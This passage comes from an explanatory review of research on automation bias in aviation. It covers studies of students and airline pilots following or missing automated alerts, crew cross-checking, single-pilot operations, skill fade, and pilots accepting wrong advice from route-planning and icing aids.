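Two further scenarios complicate the comparison with the cockpit. In one, 69 students imagined driving home in a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating. In the other, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether to shut it down. On average, students again showed no preference for the computer. But they tended to follow whichever source called for action, even when the other was more reliable. In the car they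 did this mainly when they could stop in a safe neighbourhood, and at the reactor they did it most when doing nothing might release radioactivity.

This preference for action could explain some of the shutdowns in the 1998 pilot experiment, where only the fire message called for one. A pilot who would rather act than wait might also have shut down the engine if a gauge had shown a fire and the computer had not. In the aircraft scenario, both sources called for a shutdown, so it was a cleaner test of trust in the computer, but it was less like the situation the pilots in the 1998 experiment faced.

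A written choice is a weak test of what people do under pressure. Skitka's students had no joystick to handle or gauges to watch, and they knew exactly how reliable each source was, which pilots seldom do. The pilots in the fire experiment also gave sensible answers on paper, but those answers didn't match what they had done in the simulator. Skitka also drew the inference by elimination, with no record of where the W/PANES students looked. People might look at a gauge without either taking in the reading or consciously rejecting it.

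Manzey and colleagues recorded which readings their student participants checked. The students had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph to see its reading for ten seconds, and the software logged every click. Of the 18 students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis in the first experiment, only 7 had skipped a reading they needed. The other 11 had opened every reading necessary to discover that the aid was wrong.

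Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something didn't fit. Those who accepted the wrong diagnosis went through the readings at their usual pace. If they had noticed the conflict and considered it before deciding to trust the computer, they would probably have slowed down too. Manzey and colleagues therefore suspected that these students had looked at the readings without paying attention to what they saw.

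To test this, they stopped the second experiment as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the student had checked and what the readings were. Of the 11 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the necessary readings. Another 4 had opened them all but couldn't report them correctly. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he couldn't clearly explain why he had followed it anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only 4 failed to recall the readings they had checked.

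Skitka therefore seems to have been right that people seldom knowingly follow the computer against the evidence, although 11 errors are too few to say how seldom. But failure to check explains only about half of the errors in these two experiments. Four students looked at the readings but reported them wrongly. Three of them said that a nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much too low. They may have misread it because they expected a normal value, or read it correctly and misremembered it moments later. The same uncertainty applies to the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that never appeared. In either case, a pilot could look at the right gauge, as training requires, and still not notice that it contradicts the message.

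## Do two pilots catch more automation errors than one?

Skitka found that students working in pairs were no better than students working alone at noticing what an automated aid had missed or at rejecting its wrong instructions. It is less clear whether the same is true of airline pilots, who train to check each other's work. In theory, a second pilot should help a great deal, because one might notice a gauge reading that the other looked at without taking in.

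Suppose one person misses 31 percent of the problems that no alert announces. If a second person independently misses the same share, both will miss only about 9.6 percent of the problems. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because some problems are harder to notice than others. If people missed half of the problems 60 percent of the time and the other half 2 percent of the time, each person would still miss 31 percent, but both would miss about 18 percent. Even then, the second person would catch over 40 percent of the problems the first missed.

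### Students alone and in pairs

Skitka tested 144 students on the W/PANES task, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. They had the same kind of automated aid as in the comparison with unaided students. Over four trials, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student acted as pilot, tracking the target and pressing all the buttons, and the other acted as co-pilot. Both knew they were responsible for watching the gauges and the map.

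On average, the individuals and pairs missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31 percent) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number.

Skitka doesn't give separate averages for individuals and pairs, so we can't tell how close they were. But the experiment was large enough to rule out the full benefit of independent checking. If pairs had gained that benefit, the overall average of 1.85 missed events would mean that individuals missed about 2.6 and pairs about 1.1. Given how much the scores varied, that gap of 1.5 events would be about four times its standard error (the amount such a gap typically varies by chance), so the experiment would almost certainly have detected it. It could easily have failed to detect a gap of half an event, so the second student may have helped a little.

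Skitka also gave the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems with two-digit numbers, to stand in for navigation and radio duties. Students working alone didn't have this extra task. It made the pairs more like an airline crew, but it also meant that the co-pilot was often looking at something else. Two people who only had to watch might have caught more. A co-pilot who noticed a problem couldn't press the button and had to tell the pilot in time. A gauge in its red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded.

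### Instructions and prompts to verify

The same experiment compared three kinds of instruction. One group of students learned that they could check the aid's messages against the gauges and map, and a second group learned that they must. A third group learned that they must check, and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Instruction | Average number of wrong instructions followed (out of 6) |
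|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
| Must check | 3.31 |
| Must check, and taught about the two errors | 2.59 |

The teaching had no effect on omission errors. In the abstract of the journal version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern.

Skitka reports that the students who learned about the two errors made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the other groups. The published averages and spreads support only one of these two comparisons. With about 32 individuals or pairs in each group, the gap between the taught group and the "could check" group is about three times its standard error, which is fairly convincing. The gap between the taught group and the "must check" group is only about one and a half times its standard error, which chance could easily produce. The test statistic for the overall effect of instruction, 12.80, also looks too high. The averages and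 spreads imply a value nearer 4, which would still be statistically significant. Teaching people about automation bias therefore probably reduces commission errors more than ordinary instruction does, but it is uncertain how much it adds to ordering them to check.

Even the students who had been taught followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. They also did the task right after the teaching, but an airline would need the effect to last for months.

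For half of the participants, the aid added the word "Verify" to every instruction. This made no significant difference to either kind of error. The word appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so it didn't show which ones were wrong. It also couldn't help with unannounced events, because the aid displayed no instruction for them.

This may also explain why the teaching reduced only commission errors. A wrong instruction can remind people of what they learned and prompt them to check the gauge. To avoid omission errors, they have to keep checking without a reminder. Skitka told the taught students to do this, but it is harder to keep up while tracking a target.

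### Professional crews

A parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center, which Mosier published with Skitka and two others in 2001, used professional pilots in a simulator. According to Skitka, it had only two-person crews, and the student experiment was meant to supply the comparison with people working alone. Some accounts nevertheless describe the NASA study as a comparison of crews with lone pilots.

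Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem for these professional crews, so a second pilot doesn't eliminate the errors. Without a group of lone pilots, though, we can't tell how many errors a second pilot prevents. The 1998 experiment tested lone pilots, but they were different people in different sessions, so a difference in error rates might have nothing to do with crew size.

Airline crews might well do better than pairs of students, because airlines teach them how to work together. This training is called crew resource management. Shively, Lachter and colleagues, in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, describe how it developed after accidents in which crews had worked together poorly. Pilots learn to expect errors from everyone, themselves included, and to point them out without blame. In one technique, a pilot says aloud what he intends to do, the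 other pilot checks that it is right, and both watch the result. The students had no such training, and the student acting as pilot could press a button without asking anyone.

The technique is better suited to commission errors than to omission errors. A pilot who is about to act on a false message announces the action, which gives the other pilot a chance to object. The other pilot may still not object, and half of the two-pilot crews in the bird-strike experiment shut down the healthier engine. When both pilots have overlooked a problem, neither proposes an action for the other to verify.

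### Why might a second person add so little?

One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a computer screen. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as when working alone. An effect that large on each member of a pair would cancel the benefit of a second observer. If each person missed 56 percent of events instead of 31 percent, the two together would miss about 31 percent, the same as one person working alone.

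The presence of other people can also have the opposite effect. In a 1920 experiment that Skitka describes, 93 percent of participants came up with more word associations when others were present. One theory that would explain both kinds of result is that the presence of others strengthens whatever a person is already most inclined to do. A student who habitually scans the gauges should then scan them more diligently beside a co-pilot, but one who habitually follows the aid's recommendations might follow them more readily.

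Two pilots can also miss the same problem when neither is loafing, because they have the same expectations. Both know that the automation alerts them to nearly everything, so both have reason to look less often at the instruments it monitors. Making each pilot feel more responsible might reduce loafing, but it wouldn't necessarily make them look in different places.

*Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) found evidence of such an overlap. Jarvis recorded the eye movements of 17 Boeing 737 crews from two large British airlines as they flew busy arrivals into Heathrow in a full-motion simulator. Each pilot served as pilot flying and as pilot monitoring, once with the autopilot on and once with it off. For 375 seconds of each arrival, Jarvis added up how long each pilot looked at the attitude display, which shows pitch and bank, and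 at the main navigation display.

| Display and pilot | Autopilot off (seconds) | Autopilot on (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude display, pilot flying | 213 | 48 |
| Attitude display, pilot monitoring | 58 | 40 |
| Navigation display, pilot flying | 18 | 52 |
| Navigation display, pilot monitoring | 36 | 50 |

With the autopilot off, the pilots divided the work to some extent. The pilot flying concentrated on the attitude display, and the pilot monitoring spent twice as long on the navigation display as the pilot flying did. With the autopilot on, this division almost disappeared, because both pilots looked less at attitude and more at navigation, and their totals for the two displays became nearly the same. Jarvis calls this parallel monitoring. He suggests that in some accidents attributed to inadequate monitoring, both pilots may have been monitoring actively but looking in the same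 places.

The totals don't show how often both pilots looked at the same display at once. If their glances at the attitude display never coincided, at least one pilot was looking at it for 88 of the 375 seconds with the autopilot on. If the pilot monitoring looked only when the pilot flying did, that falls to 48 seconds. Either way, neither pilot was looking at it for more than three-quarters of the time.

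That isn't necessarily dangerous, because a pilot can read the display at a glance and return to it often. The experiment also used only normal arrivals, so it couldn't test whether the overlap would make a crew miss a failure. Jarvis acknowledges that the pattern may be particular to arrivals, when navigation demands a lot of attention.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority advises pilots to monitor their instruments with the autopilot on just as they would when flying by hand. Jarvis considers this unrealistic because pilots learn from experience that the attitude display rarely shows anything unexpected while the autopilot is flying, so watching it as closely would take continual conscious effort. He recommends research into how the two pilots could complement each other's monitoring. For example, an airline might assign each pilot different instruments to watch. The eye-tracking results make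 this worth testing but don't show that it would work.

### When one of the two pilots is resting

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights would need fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this an extended minimum-crew operation. Single-pilot operation would go further, with one pilot for the whole flight. EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace research centres to study whether such operations could be as safe as today's two-pilot flights.

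Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, gave nine crews two problems each in an Airbus A350 simulator. In one, a passenger became seriously ill, and in the other, two hydraulic systems failed one after the other. Each problem began with the first officer alone at the controls and the captain outside the simulator, pretending to rest. The captain returned about two minutes after being called, but was not supposed to take part in decisions until 15 minutes after the call. This delay represented the time people need to recover fully after waking.

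In 8 of the 18 runs, the first officer decided to divert without waiting for the captain to return and recover. In 4 of those 8, the crew corrected the first choice of airport once the captain was back on duty. One first officer had chosen an airport without realising that it was closed, and noticed the mistake himself while explaining his decision to the captain. A second pilot can therefore help without spotting the error, by giving the first pilot a reason to go back over a decision.

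Another first officer accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because this set off another alert. Pilots also noted that a lone pilot could repeat a controller's instruction correctly over the radio but enter it wrongly in the autopilot. A second pilot who heard the instruction could compare it with the setting.

Full crews still made some questionable decisions. After the hydraulic failures, three crews calculated their landing distance without including the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft on the runway and were still working. By that calculation, the runways at all the nearby airports were too short, so the crews flew on to London, which added about an hour to the flight. They did this although the aircraft's display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. Rutten and colleagues could not establish whether the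 crews had left out the reversers on purpose.

These examples show what cross-checking can do, but they involve few automation errors. The alerting system reported the hydraulic failures clearly and correctly, and some crews said that a less clear failure might have been harder to diagnose. Both problems began with a lone pilot, so the study didn't measure how a full crew would have handled them from the start. We can't infer from it how many false alerts or unannounced failures the second pilot would have caught.

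In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) judge that an aircraft system might perform some predictable cross-checks, but that current technology certainly can't do so for all tasks and decisions. They consider failures that produce plausible but wrong data the hardest to detect, whether there is one pilot or two. Their example is a false position caused by fake GPS signals. An automatic cross-check that used the same signals might also miss the error, and the pilot could also come to rely on the absence of an alert.

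### Workload and incapacitation

A second pilot also shares the workload, besides noticing errors. In the A350 experiment, three of the nine first officers rated their mental workload between 8 and 10 after the hydraulic failures, even though the autopilot was working throughout. Rutten and colleagues took these ratings to mean that the pilots were near or at their limit. Many of the captains began to help before the 15 minutes were up, for example by calculating the aircraft's landing performance, so coping alone for that long would probably be harder than it was in the experiment.

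The second pilot can also take over if the first becomes ill or falls asleep. The final report by Rutten and colleagues cites a 1971 study in which simulated subtle incapacitation took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to detect. That is slow, but cabin crew who looked in every 15 minutes might take much longer, and a cargo flight may have no cabin crew. In another of the project's simulator experiments, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was at the controls. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

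A pilot asleep elsewhere on the aircraft can't always take over at once. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act effectively for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask.

Even if a second pilot caught no automation errors, airlines would still need someone to share the work in an emergency and take over from an incapacitated colleague. Technology that solved those problems wouldn't replace the second pilot's cross-checks. For example, a system that detects a sleeping pilot doesn't help an alert pilot who believes a false warning.

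EASA published the project's final report in June 2025. It concludes that nobody can currently show that extended minimum-crew operations would be as safe as normal ones, according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the loss of cross-checking among the risks that today's cockpits can't adequately reduce, along with incapacitation, fatigue and drowsiness. EASA has paused its work towards allowing such flights. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that cockpits would first need automatic safety backups and systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) reports that Airbus was expected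 to continue its research.

EASA's conclusion is about missing evidence, not a measured increase in accidents. Accident records might eventually help fill that gap, but they need careful interpretation. In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration announced that it would stop granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the agency cited widespread breaches of the exemptions' conditions and an accident rate about twice that of other Citations flown by one pilot. Both groups had a single pilot, so the comparison doesn't measure how many accidents a second pilot would have prevented.

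## Are experienced pilots less susceptible?

Experience seems to make pilots better at monitoring, but it doesn't make them immune to automation bias. The kind of experience also matters, because flying hours, knowledge of a particular system and experience of its failures don't always go together. A captain who has just moved to a new type of airliner has many flying hours but little familiarity with its automation. A first officer who has flown the same type for years may know its automation thoroughly but never have seen it fail.

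Much of the research on experienced airline pilots measures something other than automation bias, such as how well they fly without automation or what they think about while the automation is flying. Pilots who are out of practice or thinking about something else may be less likely to catch a wrong automated cue, but that doesn't show that they would follow it.

### Flying hours

Singh and colleagues (1998), in *Cognitive Ergonomics of Cockpit Automation*, gave the same monitoring task to non-pilots and to pilots who averaged about 440 flying hours. The pilots detected more failures than the non-pilots but still did worse under automation. This is evidence of complacency, but we can't infer from it whether the pilots would have been any better at rejecting a wrong instruction.

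The pilots' advantage may not have come from their hours. Flight training teaches people to scan instruments, and people who choose to become pilots may already be unusually good at it. 440 hours is also very little by airline standards. The Boeing 747-400 pilots whom Casner later tested averaged 17,844 hours, and we can't assume that the benefit keeps growing up to that level.

Nearly all the pilots in the 1998 experiment by Mosier and colleagues acted on the false fire message, despite their experience in glass cockpits. The result therefore can't show whether pilots with more hours were somewhat less susceptible. Such a difference would be easier to detect in their responses to the unannounced failures in the same experiment. But a correlation between hours and errors would still be hard to interpret, because pilots with more hours are older on average, and more of them learned to fly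 before glass cockpits were common.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't remove it. According to the review, complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. Practice might make the manual tasks easier and free some attention, but the pilot must still decide to use it to watch a system that almost never fails.

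### Familiarity with a system, and having seen it fail

In *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward surveyed Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a large American airline and found that those with more experience of automation felt more comfortable with it. The survey measured attitudes, not errors, and pilots may be comfortable with a system because they understand it well enough to know when to check it.

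Some pilots suspect a less reassuring explanation. One pilot with 36 years in high-performance jets, who also checked other pilots on airline flights, blamed complacency and unwarranted trust. He wrote in survey comments published by the Flight Safety Foundation that most of the pilots he flew with did not back up the automation with raw data. He was well placed to see how they worked, but this is one person's impression, and an observer can easily miss a glance at a gauge.

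Long use of a reliable system gives a pilot little experience of its failures. Suppose an alerting system produced a false fire message once in every 100,000 flight hours on average. A pilot who flew with it for 18,000 hours, most of a long career, would have about a one-in-six chance of ever seeing one. He would also have seen the system work correctly thousands of times, so more hours could reasonably make him trust it more.

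Seeing a failure seems to make people more careful, as it did the students in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment. The experiment provides direct evidence about susceptibility to wrong cues, but only within a single session. An airline pilot might see a false message in the simulator and not see another for years, by which time the effect could have worn off.

Being new to a system does not seem to protect pilots much either. General aviation pilots who were probably unused to an EICAS monitored their engines less well with one than without.

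### What pilots think about during an automated arrival

Werfelman (2014), in *What Were They Thinking*, describes an experiment in which Casner and Schooler asked nine captains and nine first officers to fly an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged more than 11,000 flying hours, 69 percent of them in advanced cockpits.

The pilots had to cross one point on the route at 16,000 feet and another at 6,000 feet and 250 knots. They could choose between two levels of automation. At the higher level, the flight management computer worked out when to start descending and how to meet the altitude and speed limits. At the lower level, the computer steered the aircraft between the points on the map, but the pilots took more responsibility for altitude and speed.

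Every two minutes, a researcher sitting behind the pilots asked the one at the controls to classify his thoughts. He answered "1" if he was thinking about the task at hand, "2" if about another aspect of the flight, such as planning ahead, and "3" if about something unrelated to the flight. Each pilot answered eight times, which gave 144 answers.

With the higher level of automation, pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the rest of the flight, which is what designers hope for. But at either level, when pilots were meeting the altitude and speed limits, their thoughts often moved on to something unrelated. They concentrated on the immediate task when they had trouble, and had fewer unrelated thoughts while entering something into the automation.

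Overall, the pilots' minds wandered from the flight about 30 percent of the time. Earlier studies had found roughly the same share in people's waking lives, so the pilots weren't unusually inattentive. The true figure could be higher, since pilots may not like to admit to daydreaming in front of a colleague and a researcher.

None of this measures automation bias, because the researchers gave the pilots no wrong cue to follow or reject. It does suggest why a pilot with thousands of hours might miss an unannounced failure, since he is most likely to be caught off guard when everything seems to be going well. Casner and Schooler think the pilots may have been responding rationally to cockpits that leave them little else to think about. They cite a 2006 study by one of them in which even perfunctory conversation about where the aircraft was and where it was going reversed the loss of awareness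 that seemed to come with advanced navigation equipment.

### Which skills fade?

Pilots have to be able to check the automation as well as remember to do it. For example, airlines expect crews to confirm the flight management computer's descent point with a rough calculation. Losing 23,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute takes 11.5 minutes, and an aircraft covering 5.5 nautical miles a minute travels about 63 nautical miles in that time. Pilots who no longer do such sums easily may accept a wrong answer because they have nothing to compare it with.

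In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills, such as scanning instruments and moving the controls, lasted well. Their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures and picturing the aircraft's position, deteriorated significantly. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern in airline pilots who fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation.

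The researchers tested sixteen working 747-400 pilots in a simulator. Each flew beside another 747 pilot who carried out routine tasks on request but had been told not to point out problems. The pilots flew with the autopilot on, by hand with the flight director's guidance, and by hand without it. The researchers counted a deviation when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or drove a course indicator to the end of its scale.

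During the arrival, pilots flying by hand without the flight director missed 7 of 48 speed assignments and 5 of 48 altitude assignments. With the autopilot, they missed 4 speed assignments and 1 altitude assignment. They left the assigned course only once in 48 assignments when flying without guidance. The differences during the arrival were not statistically significant. The pilots did this well even though only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and flight director off. They had more trouble in the missed approach, when the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

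The pilots had much more trouble navigating without the flight management computer. They had to use ground radio beacons and a paper chart, which none of the 16 practised on their own flights. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the approach, six didn't fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four didn't begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

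Casner and colleagues conclude that hand-eye skills survive long use of automation better than cognitive skills do. This fits the 1971 result, but the design is weaker. They had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation, so they can't tell how much skill anyone had lost. We also can't compare the error rates directly, because staying within 300 feet of an altitude may be easier than flying an unfamiliar approach from beacons.

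Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) quotes Hansman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who considered sixteen pilots a reasonable number because such simulator studies are difficult and expensive. That is fair, but such a small sample still limits the precision of the results.

Casner and colleagues also asked these pilots about their thoughts about every two minutes. The pilots had unrelated thoughts 20.0 percent of the time with the autopilot on, 11.7 percent when flying by hand with the flight director, and 6.9 percent when flying by hand without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). With only sixteen pilots, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8.

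The researchers suggest that the pilots who made more errors had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated, and so had lost their skills. That may be right, but a few hours in a simulator can't show what a pilot has been doing for years. Those pilots may simply be less attentive than the others, and would have navigated worse even if they had never used a flight management computer.

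The navigation errors can't themselves be automation bias, because the pilots had no computer to trust.

### Instrument failures without an alert

The same sixteen pilots also faced three instrument failures, which come closer to testing for omission errors. The researchers had secretly disabled the EICAS warnings that would normally report them. In one, the pilot's altimeter lagged, and in another his heading indicator was wrong, but other cockpit instruments still showed the correct altitude and heading. In the third, a blockage in the air-pressure sensing system made every airspeed reading wrong.

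| Failure | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Consequence | Diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 left the assigned altitude | 13 |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 left the assigned heading | 9 |
| All airspeed readings | 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning | 15 |

The pilots noticed nearly all of these failures, whereas those in the 1998 experiment missed more than half of theirs. One reason may be that these faults affected instruments the pilots were using to fly, rather than a radio frequency or altitude setting that the automation had loaded. Some may also have noticed only after another alert. A pilot who strayed more than 300 feet triggered the altitude alerter, and one who flew too slowly felt the control column shake, which warns of a stall. The published results don't separate pilots who spoke up before such an alert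 from those who spoke up after.

Pilots who noticed a problem often didn't check it properly. All five who didn't cross-check the altimeter left their assigned altitude, but so did seven of the eleven who cross-checked it. With so few pilots, a split at least that favourable to cross-checking would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time even if cross-checking had no effect.

The altimeter errors are also the reverse of automation bias. Twelve pilots disregarded the correct flight director and followed a raw instrument that was wrong. They would have done better to trust the automation, or at least to check why it didn't match the altimeter. The stall warning was genuine too. When it first went off, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose but only 5 added thrust, and half of the pilots went on to set it off between 4 and 13 times. So experienced pilots don't always follow the automation,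 and telling them to rely more on raw data wouldn't have helped here. They needed to compare several sources and work out which one had failed.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session set off the stall warning more often (a correlation of 0.76). This was the strongest association Casner and colleagues found, though the few pilots with ten or more warnings could account for much of it. The finding concerns attention and the ability to make sense of conflicting readings, and it doesn't show that these pilots would have believed a false alert.

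Seven of the sixteen pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three failures no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may repeat a few familiar failures. A pilot who has learned to recognise those may still not know how to investigate an unfamiliar one.

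## Do pilots accept a computer's advice when it is wrong?

Pilots often accept a computer's wrong advice, though not always blindly. In one experiment, four out of ten airline pilots accepted a computer's poor route around thunderstorms, and at least three of the four had worked out an alternative first. In another, pilots stalled a simulated aircraft 89 percent of the time when an icing aid gave them wrong information, compared with 30 percent when they had no aid. There is much less evidence about newer AI-based assistants.

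Advice is usually harder to check than an alarm. A pilot can compare a fire warning with the engine temperature, but no instrument shows whether a recommended route is the best available. The pilot has to think of alternatives and use knowledge that the computer lacks.

### A poor route around thunderstorms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 pilots from eight major airlines to reroute four flights around bad weather. The pilots worked alone at a computer and did not have to fly at the same time. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three planning tools:

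- With the sketching tool, the pilot drew a route on a map, and the computer worked out its fuel use, arrival time and best altitudes.
- The on-request tool could also find the shortest route within limits that the pilot set on turbulence and precipitation.
- The automatic tool did all of this, and also proposed a route at the start of each problem, using limits of no turbulence and no precipitation.

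The third problem was a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Thunderstorms lay across the route, some with tops at 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The automatic tool proposed an eastern route between two severe storms, very close to where an intense one was forecast. It did not account for uncertainty in the forecast, but summer storms in Texas can change quickly, and these two might have merged and closed the gap. A western route was better, and the tool would propose it if the pilot allowed light turbulence and precipitation.

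| Tool | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route (out of 10) | Pilots who chose the computer's route in the first problem (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 | 2 |
| On request | 3 | 9 |
| Automatic | 4 | 9 |

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues say that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, four compared with one. If the tools made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 30 percent of the time.

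The first problem is stronger evidence that a proposed route influences pilots. Nearly all the pilots who saw the computer's route took it, while most of those who sketched their own stayed further from the storm. But the computer's route was reasonable in this problem, so accepting it was not an error.

Layton and colleagues think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation. Pilots who sketched their own route had to choose it one leg at a time. In the first problem, this led them to zoom in on a leg that passed close to the storm and consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who were given a ready-made route looked at it on the national map and saw that it cleared the weather.

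On the San Antonio flight, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic tool worked out routes on more than one side of the storms. Several rejected the western route only because the display predicted moderate turbulence on the last third of it, and then went back to the computer's proposal. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. These pilots looked for other information, but they applied a stricter test to their own route than to the computer's. The turbulence display also relied on predictions, so they had to question the forecast to find the flaw in the computer's proposal.

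Some pilots who sketched their own routes, with no proposal from the computer, also chose poorly. In the second problem, four of these ten pilots chose a route into headwinds that took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Only one of the other 20 pilots did not take the better side. On the San Antonio flight, one sketching pilot went east around the entire storm system and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed. Another drew the poor eastern route himself.

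Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the pilots' performance and their flying experience, which averaged 9,300 hours in commercial aircraft. All the pilots did the problems in the same order, so those with the automatic tool had seen two good proposals before the bad one. They might have been more careful if the first proposal had been poor, as the students in Manzey and colleagues' study were after an early wrong diagnosis.

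As one remedy, Layton and colleagues suggest having the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. They caution that pilots might then consider only the routes on the screen.

### Ice on the wing or on the tail

A wrong diagnosis is especially dangerous when two faults look alike but need opposite responses, as with ice on the wing and ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back of the aircraft.

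Ice on the wing disrupts the airflow over it, so the wing can stall, or lose much of its lift, at an angle to the air that would normally be safe. The pilot recovers by pushing the nose down, which reduces the angle. The tailplane usually pushes downwards, which stops the nose from dropping. If ice makes the tailplane stall, it loses this downward push and the nose drops, so the pilot has to pull back. Extending the flaps can cause a tailplane stall because they direct more air down onto the tailplane. AOPA's *Wx Watch Tailplane Icing* describes a Piper Cherokee whose tailplane stalled violently after the pilot extended the flaps. The aircraft recovered when he let go of the flap handle.

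The nose can drop in either a wing stall or a tailplane stall. In *Wing versus Tail Stalls*, a post on a pilots' forum, ATPMBA (2003) describes a safety seminar that taught the opposite recoveries for the two stalls, and asks how a pilot would know which one he was in. Looking for ice doesn't always answer that, because pilots can't always see the tailplane. Yet Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report that 93 percent of 386 regional airline pilots surveyed relied mainly on seeing the ice. Horne warns in an article for aircraft owners and pilots that the autopilot can also hide the pitch changes that come before a tailplane stall.

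Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested two kinds of icing aid with 27 pilots in three groups of nine. One group had a status display, which showed where the ice was and left the pilot to choose the response. Another had a command display, which recommended the response. The third had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four without ice. According to Bragg and colleagues, who included Sarter, the aid was right 70 percent of the time. The simulator also reproduced buffet, the shaking of the airframe or controls that icing can cause, which pilots could use to check the aid.

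| Information from the aid | Early buffet | Stall |
|---|---|---|
| None (no aid) | 20.56% | 30.00% |
| Accurate | 7.87% | 18.08% |
| Inaccurate | 73.61% | 88.89% |

The rates for accurate and inaccurate information combine the two displays. Accurate information helped, but inaccurate information made pilots perform far worse than those who had to diagnose the ice themselves. Difficulty recognising the ice is therefore unlikely to explain most of these stalls.

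Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did the most harm with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. With a status display, pilots still have to work out what to do about the ice, which gives them a chance to notice that something doesn't fit. But a pilot who believes a wrong status display will still choose the wrong response.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues suggest a command display when the pilot must respond at once, as in a stall, and a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. An icing stall on approach fits both descriptions, because it leaves little time and a wrong response could be fatal.

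### How accurate must the aid be?

We can use the stall rates to estimate when this aid would be better than none. Suppose it is right in a proportion *p* of cases, and the stall rates for accurate and inaccurate information stay the same whatever *p* is. The overall stall rate, in percent, is then:

18.08*p* + 88.89(1 − *p*)

This equals the unaided rate of 30.00 when *p* is 58.89 ÷ 70.81, or about 0.83, so the aid would have to be right more than 83 percent of the time to reduce stalls. At 70 percent accuracy, the formula gives a stall rate of 39 percent, worse than having no aid. The same calculation for early buffet gives a break-even accuracy of 81 percent.

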